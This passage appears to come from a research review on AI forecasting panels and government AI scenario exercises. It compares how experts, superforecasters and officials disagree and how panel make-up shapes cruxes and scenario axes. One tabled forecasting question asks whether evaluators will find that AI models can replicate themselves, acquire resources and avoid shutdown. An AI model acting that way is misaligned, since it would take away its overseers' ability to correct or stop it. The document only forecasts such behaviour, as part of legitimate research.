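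Forecasts differed much more between individual experts than between professions. Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved when the panel answered. The median expert gave a 60% chance, and the different categories of expert gave similar answers. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 30% or less, and another quarter at about 81% or more. Some of that disagreement was about what counts as substantial assistance. People with high forecasts tended to include any meaningful help from AI, while people with low forecasts tended to require more.

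Replacing one expert with another from the same profession could therefore change a small panel's forecast more than replacing one profession with another. Across all questions that let respondents express uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

### Forecasts in the 2026 waves

The gap between experts' and superforecasters' ratings of AI's likely impact on society by 2040 fell by about half in the nine months to spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, from April and May of that year. Panelists rated the impact on a scale where level 8 corresponds to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among people who had also answered in the first wave, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06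 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

On some questions, the superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did. Their median year for an AI system that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had generally expected slower progress than experts. A planner who adds superforecasters to a panel for a sceptical view should first check that they still hold one.

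The same wave included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

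Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so neither is a date by which the group thinks AGI is more likely than not. Combining the experts' medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. The three-year gap between the groups is small compared with the experts' uncertainty. If AGI arrives this century, they give a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute reports one figure for all the experts, so these results don't show whether economists and computer scientists expect different dates.

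Agreement between groups doesn't make a forecast accurate. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave median forecasts between three and four hours for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the forecasts were too low, all three groups underestimated progress, and surveying a different mix of professions would not have helped.

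### A vote share reported as a probability

In the panel's first wave, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. They reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the question as one about probability, although it asked for a share of panelists.

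A vote share and a probability can differ considerably. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 5% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid description if it happens, and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her forecast of the vote is then 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 15%, or about 18%. Reading that as a probability would more than triple the chance she gives to rapid progress. The wording therefore tends to pull extreme answers towards the middle, and could make groups with different expectations look more alike.

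The institute avoided this in its next large survey by asking for the probability of each scenario. Economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%. The earlier wording may explain part of the difference from 23%, but the respondents also weren't the same people.

### Five groups and three levels of AI progress

That survey took place between October 2025 and February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, analysed forecasts from 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. They invited every winner of the Nobel prize in economics and other famous economists, but only two people from this group are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger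 and more often European than those invited. Weighting them to match the invited group had little effect on the results. Most of the analysis combines industry staff and policy researchers as "AI experts", so those results can't show whether the two groups differ.

The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
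- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, both taking everything into account and assuming each scenario in turn. The table shows the median forecasts for about 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

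| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Labour force participation | Wealth held by the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

Without assuming any scenario, economists expected growth of 2.5% and participation of 58.3%. Participation was about 62% at the time of the study, so their forecast for rapid progress amounts to a fall of seven points. They expected a fall of 2.8 points even if progress was slow, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points of the fall under rapid progress to AI, or roughly ten million workers. They acknowledge that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways.

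The groups were close on nearly everything except long-run growth. For growth up to 2030 under rapid progress, the economists' median was 3.3% and the AI experts' was 3.7%, a gap of 0.4 points. The middle half of the economists ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread four times as wide as that gap. For the late 2040s, the gap between the groups was 1.8 points. An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% growth and in a little over 13 at 5.3%.

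Under rapid progress, AI experts also expected higher unemployment in 2050 than economists did (8% against 6%) and a lower median household income ($95,000 against $100,000), despite expecting faster growth. They seem to imagine an economy that produces more but in which the typical household receives a smaller share. In a survey that asked only for overall growth forecasts, the two groups would have looked nearly the same.

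### Separating the pace of AI from its effects

Two economists might forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. Karger and colleagues divided up the variance of the forecasts, a standard measure of their spread, to find out which kind of disagreement is larger.

The researchers asked respondents for low, middle and high forecasts, both overall and assuming rapid progress, and fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers in each case. Combined with the person's probability of rapid progress, these two distributions imply a third for slow and moderate progress together. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of economists gave answers that implied an impossible third distribution, and the researchers left them out. They then pooled the remaining distributions and split the total variance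 into parts.

The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Each is also uncertain about growth within a scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise.

The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A's growth forecast for that scenario gets four times the weight of B's, because A thinks the scenario is four times as likely. Pooled growth under rapid progress is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 6% = 7.6%. In the other scenario, A gets 40% of the weight and B gets 60%, and pooled growth is 2.24%.

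Disagreement about pace depends on how far apart the two probabilities are and how much the scenario matters for growth. Each probability is 0.15 from the average, and the pooled growth rates differ by 5.36 points, so this part of the variance is 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65.

Disagreement about effects depends on how far apart A and B are within each scenario. In the rapid scenario they differ by 2 points, which with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.64. In the other scenario they differ by 0.4 points, which with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4² ≈ 0.04. Weighting the two variances by the probability of each scenario gives 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19.

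About 5.2 of the total variance of 6.0 is each forecaster's own uncertainty. The other 0.84 is disagreement between the forecasters, and 0.65 of that, or 77%, comes from pace. A and B would therefore settle most of their dispute by finding out how fast AI will progress.

The real economists showed nearly the opposite pattern. In their forecasts of growth up to 2030, disagreement about effects made up 16.1% of the total variance and disagreement about pace only 0.3%, so about 98% of their disagreement was about effects. The table shows the shares of the total variance for 2050.

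| Outcome and group | Individuals' own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: economists | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Growth: AI experts | 68.4% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| Growth: superforecasters | 81.4% | 18.2% | 0.3% |
| Participation: economists | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Participation: AI experts | 37.6% | 61.7% | 0.7% |
| Participation: superforecasters | 74.3% | 25.4% | 0.2% |
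| Wealth of richest 10%: economists | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |
| Wealth of richest 10%: AI experts | 81.6% | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| Wealth of richest 10%: superforecasters | 71.0% | 28.9% | 0.1% |

Median household income and unemployment show the same pattern. In all three groups, pace accounted for less than 5% of the disagreement on every outcome. The AI experts were the most divided group on participation, so being close to the technology doesn't seem to make people agree about its consequences.

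The paper's figures also show that nearly all of the variance in forecasts of growth and participation in 2050 clearly lies within the professions. By a rough estimate, combining economists and AI experts gives a variance only about 2% larger than the average of the two groups' separate variances, though the exact figure depends on how much weight each group gets. If the two groups had very different typical forecasts, the combined variance would be much larger.

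### Does the pace of AI matter so little?

Tom Cunningham had come to the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025). According to Karger and colleagues, he argued that people who disagree about growth mostly agree on the economics but disagree about how fast AI capabilities will advance. Their survey is some evidence against this, but several features of its design cause disagreement about capabilities to be recorded as disagreement about the effects of those capabilities.

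Merging the slow and moderate scenarios understates how much of economists' disagreement about growth comes from disagreement about the pace of AI progress. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts is counted as a disagreement about AI's effects. Economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, with the middle half giving it between 17% and 60%, compared with between 7% and 20% for rapid progress. The distortion is probably modest for growth up to 2030, since the median forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%. If everyone accepted those two figures and economists' splits between the two scenarios varied by a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, correcting for the merging would raise pace's share of the disagreement from about 2% to about 10%.

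A larger problem is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the later outcomes are for 2050. Two economists can agree that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030 and still disagree widely about what it will do twenty years later. The decomposition also counts this as disagreement about effects, which may help explain why such disagreement accounts for 11.6% of the total variance in economists' participation forecasts for 2030 but 39.7% for 2050. The 2030 forecasts avoid this problem, but growth between 2025 and 2029 can reflect only part of the impact of capabilities that AI reaches by the end of 2030.

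Karger and colleagues also point out that one respondent may imagine rapid progress that only just meets the description, while another imagines something far beyond it. They think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks than in robotics. They accept that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham's explanation could be right about disputes between those people and typical economists, even if it is wrong about disputes among the economists.

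The size of the expected effects also matters. The calculation in the worked example squares the scenario's effect on growth. The imaginary pair thought rapid progress would add more than five percentage points to growth, while most economists expected it to add about one. People who don't expect rapid AI progress to change the economy much can disagree about its probability without this affecting their growth forecasts.

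Two further results support Karger and colleagues. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average chance had only slightly higher growth forecasts than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who answered similar questions in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability than the economic study's respondents had, but made much the same economic forecasts. For panels like these, learning whether AI had matched the description of rapid progress by 2030 would leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved, though the study doesn't show that capabilities matter little to the economy of 2050.

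### A scenario dimension for economic effects

A planner who varies only AI capability between scenarios would leave out most of the range that economists consider plausible. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid, a difference of about four points. But if progress is rapid, their pooled forecast runs from about 45% at the 10th percentile to about 65% at the 90th. The low end would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce, while the high end would mean that a larger share of adults was working or looking for work than today.

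A second axis could therefore describe how strongly the economy responds to a given level of capability. This would be most useful for scenarios with rapid progress, where economists are less certain about growth. If they learned that progress had been rapid, the standard deviation of their pooled forecast of growth up to 2030 would rise by a third, from 1.49 to 1.98 points. It would fall slightly if they learned that progress had been slow or moderate. A planner limited to three scenarios could write one about slower AI and two about rapid AI, one with weak economic effects and the other with strong effects.

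"Economic effects" is too broad to be a crux, so the planner would need a more specific question. In their written explanations, economists who agreed about AI progress still differed on how fast firms would adopt AI, whether new jobs would replace the lost ones, how long productivity gains would take, and how governments would respond. One question that could be resolved by 2030 is how much output per hour has risen in the industries that use AI most. The answer would give some evidence about the strength of the effects, whereas AI's scores on tests would mostly give evidence about the capability axis.

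### Similar forecasts and different cruxes

Murphy and colleagues compared what people in each profession expect, not what would change those people's minds, so the professions could still have different cruxes, as Nora and Omar did.

The economic study allows one test of whether the groups share cruxes. Its decomposition shows how much of a group's variance would disappear, on average, if its members learned whether AI progress had been rapid. This is similar to a crux's percent of maximum, with variance in place of entropy. For growth in 2050, the figure is 5.3% for economists, 3.7% for AI experts and 3.4% for superforecasters. For participation, it is 3.7%, 4.3% and 2.7%, respectively. The answer would therefore reduce variance by a similarly small amount in all three groups. This is some evidence for shared cruxes, but it covers only one question, chosen by the researchers, and only economic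 outcomes. Growth in the next few years may reveal little about existential risk, so the professions could agree on this question and still have different cruxes for catastrophe.

Groups with similar growth forecasts can still disagree widely about policy. Economists' median forecast of growth up to 2030 was 2.5%, and the public's was 2.4%. But when Karger and colleagues asked whether the government should guarantee a job to anyone who wants one, 57.1% of the public said yes, compared with 13.7% of economists.

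Written explanations may be the best place to look for cruxes that the researchers didn't think of. Murphy and colleagues collected more than 600,000 words of explanations from experts and superforecasters, but they mainly compare people with high and low forecasts rather than different professions. Karger and colleagues had a language model list the factors that respondents mentioned, checked and adjusted the list by hand, and had a second model tag each mention so that they could compare groups. Economists most often explained their expectation of only modest growth by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers.

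Counting the reasons given by each profession would be an easy way to find candidate cruxes, since the explanations already exist. Researchers would still need to ask a follow-up question, because people often cite things they are sure of, which can't be cruxes for them.

The choice of questions could also hide differences. Murphy and colleagues drew theirs from their own earlier work, their advisers, respondents' suggestions, academic papers, policy reports, forecasting platforms and the writings of prominent people in AI. None of the 14 questions used to compare professions is about catastrophe or the loss of human control, the subjects on which Field's safety researchers differed most from everyone else.

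Safety researchers were not a separate group in either survey. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the policy category includes staff of organisations focused on the dangers of advanced AI, such as the Future of Life Institute, as well as people from general think tanks such as Brookings. Field's results suggest that these two kinds of policy researcher might differ, since only the safety researchers stood apart in that survey, and the category's median would partly hide such a difference. The new surveys therefore don't contradict Field, and a planner can accept their evidence about economists and engineers without assuming it also applies to safety researchers.

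One institute ran both surveys, but this is less of a concern because it also ran the 2023 study, in which two groups had almost no cruxes in common. A general tendency to find agreement or disagreement would not explain both results. A more likely explanation is that the organisers chose participants for their opposing views in 2023 and for their jobs in the later surveys.

Both surveys showed respondents historical figures beside many of the questions, which could make groups look more alike than they are. Karger and colleagues think their respondents may have relied on these figures too much. If so, economists and engineers would have started from the same number and moved only slightly from it. The organisers could test this by showing the figures to only half of each profession. They could also use information they already have to compare panelists who have ties to effective altruism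 with the rest of their professions, which might reveal a difference that job titles miss.

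## Government and intergovernmental scenario exercises

The studies covered so far measured forecasts but did not write scenarios. Governments have mostly done the reverse. In Britain and at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, officials and invited specialists have chosen dimensions and built scenarios on them without publishing probabilities for the scenarios. Nobody can calculate the value of information (VOI) from these exercises, but they show how planners choose dimensions in practice.

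The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote a set of scenarios in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November, and published them in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*. It released an update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios about AI progress for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

| | GO-Science, 2023 | Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | GO-Science, 2026 |
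|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner and purpose | GO-Science, for the summit and for testing UK policy | OECD, to help governments prepare for AI progress | GO-Science, with the AI Security Institute and the UK technology department, as a shared baseline for government planning |
| Participants | Over 70 experts, including officials; 29 named outsiders; 20 government bodies | 9 interviewees; reviewers from an OECD expert group; comments from 9 governments' delegations | 16 named outsiders; 13 government bodies |
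| Sectors and countries of the outsiders | Mostly British universities and institutes; 6 from Google DeepMind | 8 academics and 1 government researcher, from 7 countries | Mostly British universities, think tanks and institutes; a few companies |
| Rule for inviting them | None given | Deep knowledge of computer science or robotics | None given |
| Source of the list | Desk research and expert workshops | Literature, interviews and existing OECD indicators | The 2023 list |
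| How organisers reduced or revised it | Grouped 27 uncertainties into 5 | Limited the subject to capability | Kept the 5 and split one in two |
| Dimensions | Capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; geopolitical context | Capability | Capability; distribution and model access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation |

The 2023 figure of 70 also includes people consulted for a companion paper on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). GO-Science spoke to more than 50 experts for that paper between April and September 2023. GO-Science had little time and acknowledges that the scenarios may have missed some evidence or perspectives.

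The acknowledgements suggest which perspectives those might be. Only one of the 29 outsiders, Anton Korinek, is listed as an economist. Six people from Google DeepMind are listed, including its chief executive, but nobody from OpenAI or Meta. Seven of the 20 government bodies deal mainly with defence, intelligence, crime or domestic security. The Department for Work and Pensions, which is responsible for employment support, isn't on the list.

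### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

GO-Science says it started with 27 "sub-uncertainties", although its table lists 28. They range from whether AI can improve itself to how skilled British professionals are. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which it defines as highly uncertain factors that are important to AI's development. This definition is looser than that of a crux because it doesn't include an ultimate question that the answers should inform.

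The next step was to describe two extreme outcomes for each of the five, and this left out some of the original items. The group on the use of AI included misuse, British professional skills and unequal access to knowledge, but neither extreme mentions any of them. The geopolitical extremes omit cooperation on climate change, which was also on the list. The descriptions also combine things that could vary independently. In the "higher use" extreme, AI is part of daily life, companies disclose where they use it, and the public feels positive about it. A future in which people use AI constantly but resent it fits neither extreme.

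Five axes with two ends each allow 2^5 = 32 combinations. The team compared every end with the ends of the other axes, 40 pairs in all, and removed combinations that looked implausible or incoherent. Each pair occurs in eight of the 32 combinations, so rejecting two pairs can eliminate up to half of them. A few judgments about which ends are compatible can therefore matter more than the rating of any single uncertainty. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose a diverse and interesting final five. GO-Science doesn't report how many people voted, their professions, or which pairs the team rejected.

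It later scored the five scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each axis.

| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Access and safety are almost perfectly correlated in this set of scenarios. Both scenarios with open access are unsafe, and all three with tightly controlled access are fairly safe. An official could not use the scenarios to test a policy against unsafe AI that a few companies control, or against open models that turn out to be safe.

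Cooperation never scores above 3 in GO-Science's scenarios, so half of the geopolitical axis is unused. One likely reason is that GO-Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures. One of its main findings is that stronger international collaboration would help in every scenario. That may well be right, but no scenario shows what high cooperation would look like or whether it would solve the problems described.

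None of the scenarios includes new action by the UK government. This was the largest omission, and it was deliberate, because officials were supposed to use the scenarios to test such action. UK regulation could be among the most important uncertainties about AI for a company or a foreign government, but a rule excluded it before anyone voted.

### What changed in 2026

Only four of the 16 outside experts named in the update had also been named in 2023, yet the uncertainties stayed much the same. The project team began with the old list, decided that it still covered the main uncertainties, and made small changes after peer review. The similarity may therefore reflect the starting list rather than agreement among different specialists about what matters. As in the medical experiments with fixed questionnaires, the result is weak evidence of what the new experts would have proposed if they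 had started from nothing.

One substantial change was that labour displacement became a critical uncertainty of its own in 2026, with four items under it. In the 2023 list, jobs appeared only in the description of how people use AI. GO-Science attributes the change to feedback from reviewers, who wanted to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. At least three of the 16 outside experts, Korinek, Diane Coyle and Sam Manning, study the economics of AI.

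This is the clearest case in these exercises of outside experts changing a dimension. The report doesn't identify who gave the feedback, so it's unclear whether the economists prompted the change. A panel with no economists might have asked for it too, because employment had become a more pressing subject for the government, which by then had a unit working on AI and the future of work.

The new axis distinguishes two of the updated scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which assume the same progress in AI capability. In the first, AI mostly assists workers and the economy booms. In the second, it replaces many of them, unemployment reaches recession levels and much of the profit goes abroad. Economists' forecasts support this kind of design, since they differed far more over the effects of AI than over the pace of its progress.

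The update also filled some of the gaps in the earlier set. Its most extreme scenario, Take-Off, combines restricted access (2 out of 5) with very poor security (1 out of 5), the pairing that was missing in 2023. GO-Science also added Augmented Growth, in which allied countries agree on safety standards, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Neither change required a new uncertainty. Planners who agree on the dimensions can still give policymakers quite different futures to prepare for, depending on which combinations they pick.

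### The OECD's single dimension

The four scenarios in the OECD paper differ in how far AI capabilities advance by 2030. Progress stalls at roughly the level of late 2025, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of task. The paper has no axis for safety, access or geopolitics. Hobbs and colleagues judge all four scenarios plausible and assign them no probabilities.

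The lack of a safety axis seems to be due more to the interview questions than to the choice of interviewees. The organisers chose the nine interviewees for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, but two of them were Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the best-known researchers warning that people could lose control of AI. They would presumably have had something to say about safety. However, all eight questions were about capability, including when AI might exceed human performance and how much human help it would need. Even if all nine interviewees had shared Russell's concerns, they would have had little opportunity to add a safety axis.

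The restriction came from the OECD's plan of work. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios. According to the OECD (2025), the group planned at a meeting in March of that year to look first at how AI might evolve, and later to use the results to discuss AI's effects on particular sectors and topics. Capability scenarios were one of the first projects.

The same group had worked on a much broader list two years earlier. OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) describes a survey, begun in August 2023, of 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions. Members had commented on a draft, and the organisers planned to use the results to create scenarios. The list included solutions because advising governments was part of the group's job. OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) lists suggesting policy approaches among the group's tasks, along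 with identifying milestones in AI development. Policy was thus prominent in the group's work when the OECD asked about it, but absent when the question was about capability.

The comparison is imperfect because the broader list went to the whole expert group, while the interviews for the capability paper involved nine technical specialists. But the whole group and delegations from nine governments also commented on the capability paper, and it still had only one dimension. Involving policy people was evidently not enough to produce a policy dimension, at least once the organisers had settled the subject.

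The technical focus did produce more detail about capability. The paper divides capability into nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, and offers eight variations on the main scenarios. In one, AI does very well on computers but robots lag behind. In another, AI is highly capable but poor at learning from experience. GO-Science puts these differences on one capability axis, so it would give similar scores to two futures that a factory owner would find very different.

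### One framework, different users

GO-Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. The department stopped treating capability as an uncertainty and assumed that AI would be highly capable. It reasoned that the strategic question for health and care was how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI, and who would gain from it, rather than whether such AI would exist. It then reinterpreted the remaining uncertainties for health care. For instance, global cooperation became partly a question of whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it.

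The department used only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector, but only to test and refine scenarios it had already selected. An uncertainty that came first on the general list therefore disappeared for the department because of its own decisions rather than a new panel's opinion about AI.

The range of capability outcomes narrows from one exercise to the next. The OECD considered four rates of progress, including a stall. GO-Science considered three, and even its lowest capability score describes AI substantially better than that of 2026. The health department kept only the upper two, so if AI progress slows, it could find that it has planned for tools that don't work well enough to use. Each decision may be reasonable for its purpose, but a reader who saw only the health scenarios could easily mistake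 a planning assumption for a forecast.

The British and OECD exercises also shared people. Dexter Docherty, a co-author of the OECD paper, advised on the 2023 British scenarios, and his co-author Hamish Hobbs advised on the 2026 update. The OECD interviewed Nick Jennings, who also advised GO-Science in 2023. Parts of the capability descriptions in the two 2026 reports are nearly identical, including a sentence about what robots can do in the most advanced scenario. Where the two exercises describe similar paths for AI capability, they shouldn't be counted as independent panels reaching the same answer.

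### Why access and geopolitics appear

Access and geopolitics could have become axes in the British scenarios because officials proposed them, because the government needed to plan for them, or because the exercise was about society as a whole. Government bodies sat on the working group and the steering group in 2023 and took part in the workshops, so they had ample opportunity to influence the list. But GO-Science doesn't record who suggested each item, so the published documents don't show whether officials proposed these two. The outsiders also included people who work on policy, among them two of the six from Google DeepMind, so the panel wouldn't have been purely technical even without the officials.

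A broad question evidently still leaves planners a good deal of choice about what to use as axes. Both British reports cover effects on the economy, public services and daily life, but none of the five axes used in 2023 is mainly about such effects. GO-Science describes the updated scenarios as deliberately "techno-political" and says that the critical uncertainties don't focus explicitly on effects on society. Loneliness, inequality and the quality of jobs appear in the stories but are not axes.

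There is more evidence that the commissioner's needs influence these exercises. Those needs explain why the 2023 scenarios exclude UK policy, why the OECD paper covers only capability, and why the health department dropped capability. They could also plausibly explain the access and geopolitics axes. The British government can't decide whether an American company releases its best model, or whether the United States and China cooperate, so it has to prepare for different outcomes. The company does decide whether to release its model, so its planners might reasonably leave that off their axes. Two panels with the same beliefs about AI could therefore choose different axes because they advise different clients.

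For public workshops in 2023, GO-Science commissioned a research company to bring together 32 people with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI. They discussed the importance of safety, capability, use and "constraints", but geopolitics wasn't among the factors they ranked. Laws and regulation had been excluded from the scenarios, but the organisers added them to the "constraints" axis for the workshops because they wanted participants to be able to discuss them.

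Participants agreed that safety was the highest priority, but a priority isn't necessarily a crux. They also saw the scenarios only after the experts had chosen them, so the participants' views could not affect the axes.

Organisers of a future exercise could learn more about the influence of officials by asking officials and AI researchers for separate lists of uncertainties before any joint workshop. The 2023 vote on 13 combinations could also help if the records show who voted for what. Even a breakdown by officials, company staff and academics would show whether these groups wanted different futures on the final list, though not whether they would have started with different uncertainties.

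## How a change of panel reorders the cruxes and the scenario dimensions

GO-Science did not publish its experts' individual votes, so outsiders can't work out which axes a different panel would have produced. A rough calculation of this kind is possible for the 2023 study of skeptics and concerned participants, because Rosenberg and colleagues published both groups' scores on the same 37 questions. The calculations below combine the two groups as an illustration and are not findings of the study.

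The table gives each group's median percent of maximum for six questions about events by 2030.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers: will at least three of five named researchers say their forecast of catastrophe has halved? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| War: will at least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia be officially at war for a year or more? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
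| Alignment solution: will most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluation: will evaluators conclude that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters: will the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
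| Lethal technology: will top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |

### Averaging percentages of the maximum

Suppose a share w of a panel's members are concerned and the rest are skeptics. If each group's median stands for all its members, a question's average score is w times the concerned figure plus (1 − w) times the skeptics' figure. For the three questions that can come first, this gives:

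- Alignment researchers: 2.43w
- Evaluation: 1.35w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 + 0.45w
- Superforecasters: 0.43w + 1.15(1 − w) = 1.15 − 0.72w

The superforecaster question ranks first on a panel with few concerned members. The evaluation question overtakes it when the concerned share of the panel, w, reaches 0.25/1.17, or about 21%, where 0.90 + 0.45w = 1.15 − 0.72w. The alignment researcher question overtakes the evaluation question when w reaches 0.90/1.98, or about 45%, where 2.43w = 0.90 + 0.45w.

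A planner who needs two axes cares more about which two questions rank highest than about their order. The top two are the questions about superforecasters and evaluation until w reaches about 37%, those about evaluation and alignment researchers until about 57%, and those about alignment researchers and war after that. On an evenly divided panel of 22, replacing two skeptics with concerned members would be enough to put the war question in the top two instead of the evaluation question.

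These thresholds are less precise than they look, because the median of a mixed panel isn't the weighted average of its groups' medians and because the scores are unstable. The scores above come from forecasts that took about an hour. Participants also answered a slightly different version of the evaluation question in about ten minutes, and that version scored 1.74% among the concerned and only 0.05% among the skeptics. With those figures, the evaluation question would not lead at any mix, and the lead would pass directly from superforecasters to alignment researchers at about 37%. The median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe if the question resolved yes was 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one. Giving the skeptics more time to think could therefore change the result as much as replacing several of them.

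### Averaging absolute VOI

The results are very different if the planner averages VOI itself. The alignment researcher question has a median VOI of 0.0064 for the concerned group and zero for the skeptics, while the superforecaster question has 0.00031 and 0.00016. If w is the concerned group's share of the panel, the alignment researcher question leads when 0.0064w is greater than 0.00016 + 0.00015w. This is true once w exceeds about 2.6%, or roughly one concerned member for every 38 skeptics.

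A change of panel reorders the cruxes because the maximum possible value of information (VOI) depends on a person's forecast. The maximum is about 71 times as high at 25%, the concerned group's median forecast at the start of the study, as at 0.1%, the skeptics' median. If a question has a VOI of 1% of the maximum for one person at each forecast, the concerned person's VOI adds as much to the average as the VOIs of 71 skeptics.

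Taking the median across the whole panel would give another result. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the alignment researcher question would not have changed their forecast at all, while everyone in the concerned group would have lowered theirs if the answer were yes. If those proportions held on a mixed panel, more than half its members would score the question at zero as long as w was below about 36%, so the median would also be zero.

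Even within one group, the ranking of cruxes depends on the measure. The evaluation question is the skeptics' second-highest crux for 2030 by percent of maximum, but their eighth by absolute VOI. Dividing by the maximum can't reorder one person's cruxes, but it can reorder the group's, because the skeptics' initial forecasts ranged from 0.0000001% to 3% and their maximums differed enormously.

The pooling rule can therefore matter as much as recruitment. Averaging absolute VOI makes sense if the aim is to find the questions that would most improve the panel's forecasts, but the most uncertain members will largely determine the ranking. Averaging percent of maximum gives nearly certain members more influence, including over questions that would barely change their forecasts. Organisers who publish only one ranking should at least explain why they chose its pooling rule.

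### Testing the result with individual forecasts

An analyst could improve on averaged medians because the individual forecasts are public. The study's replication package, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, lists each participant's group and conditional forecasts under an alias. To imitate a panel of 20 with six concerned members, the analyst could draw six people at random from the concerned group and 14 from the skeptics, allowing repeats. The analyst would then calculate each person's VOI for each question, combine the scores under each pooling rule and record the top two questions. Repeating this a few thousand times for each mix would show how often each question ranks in the top two.

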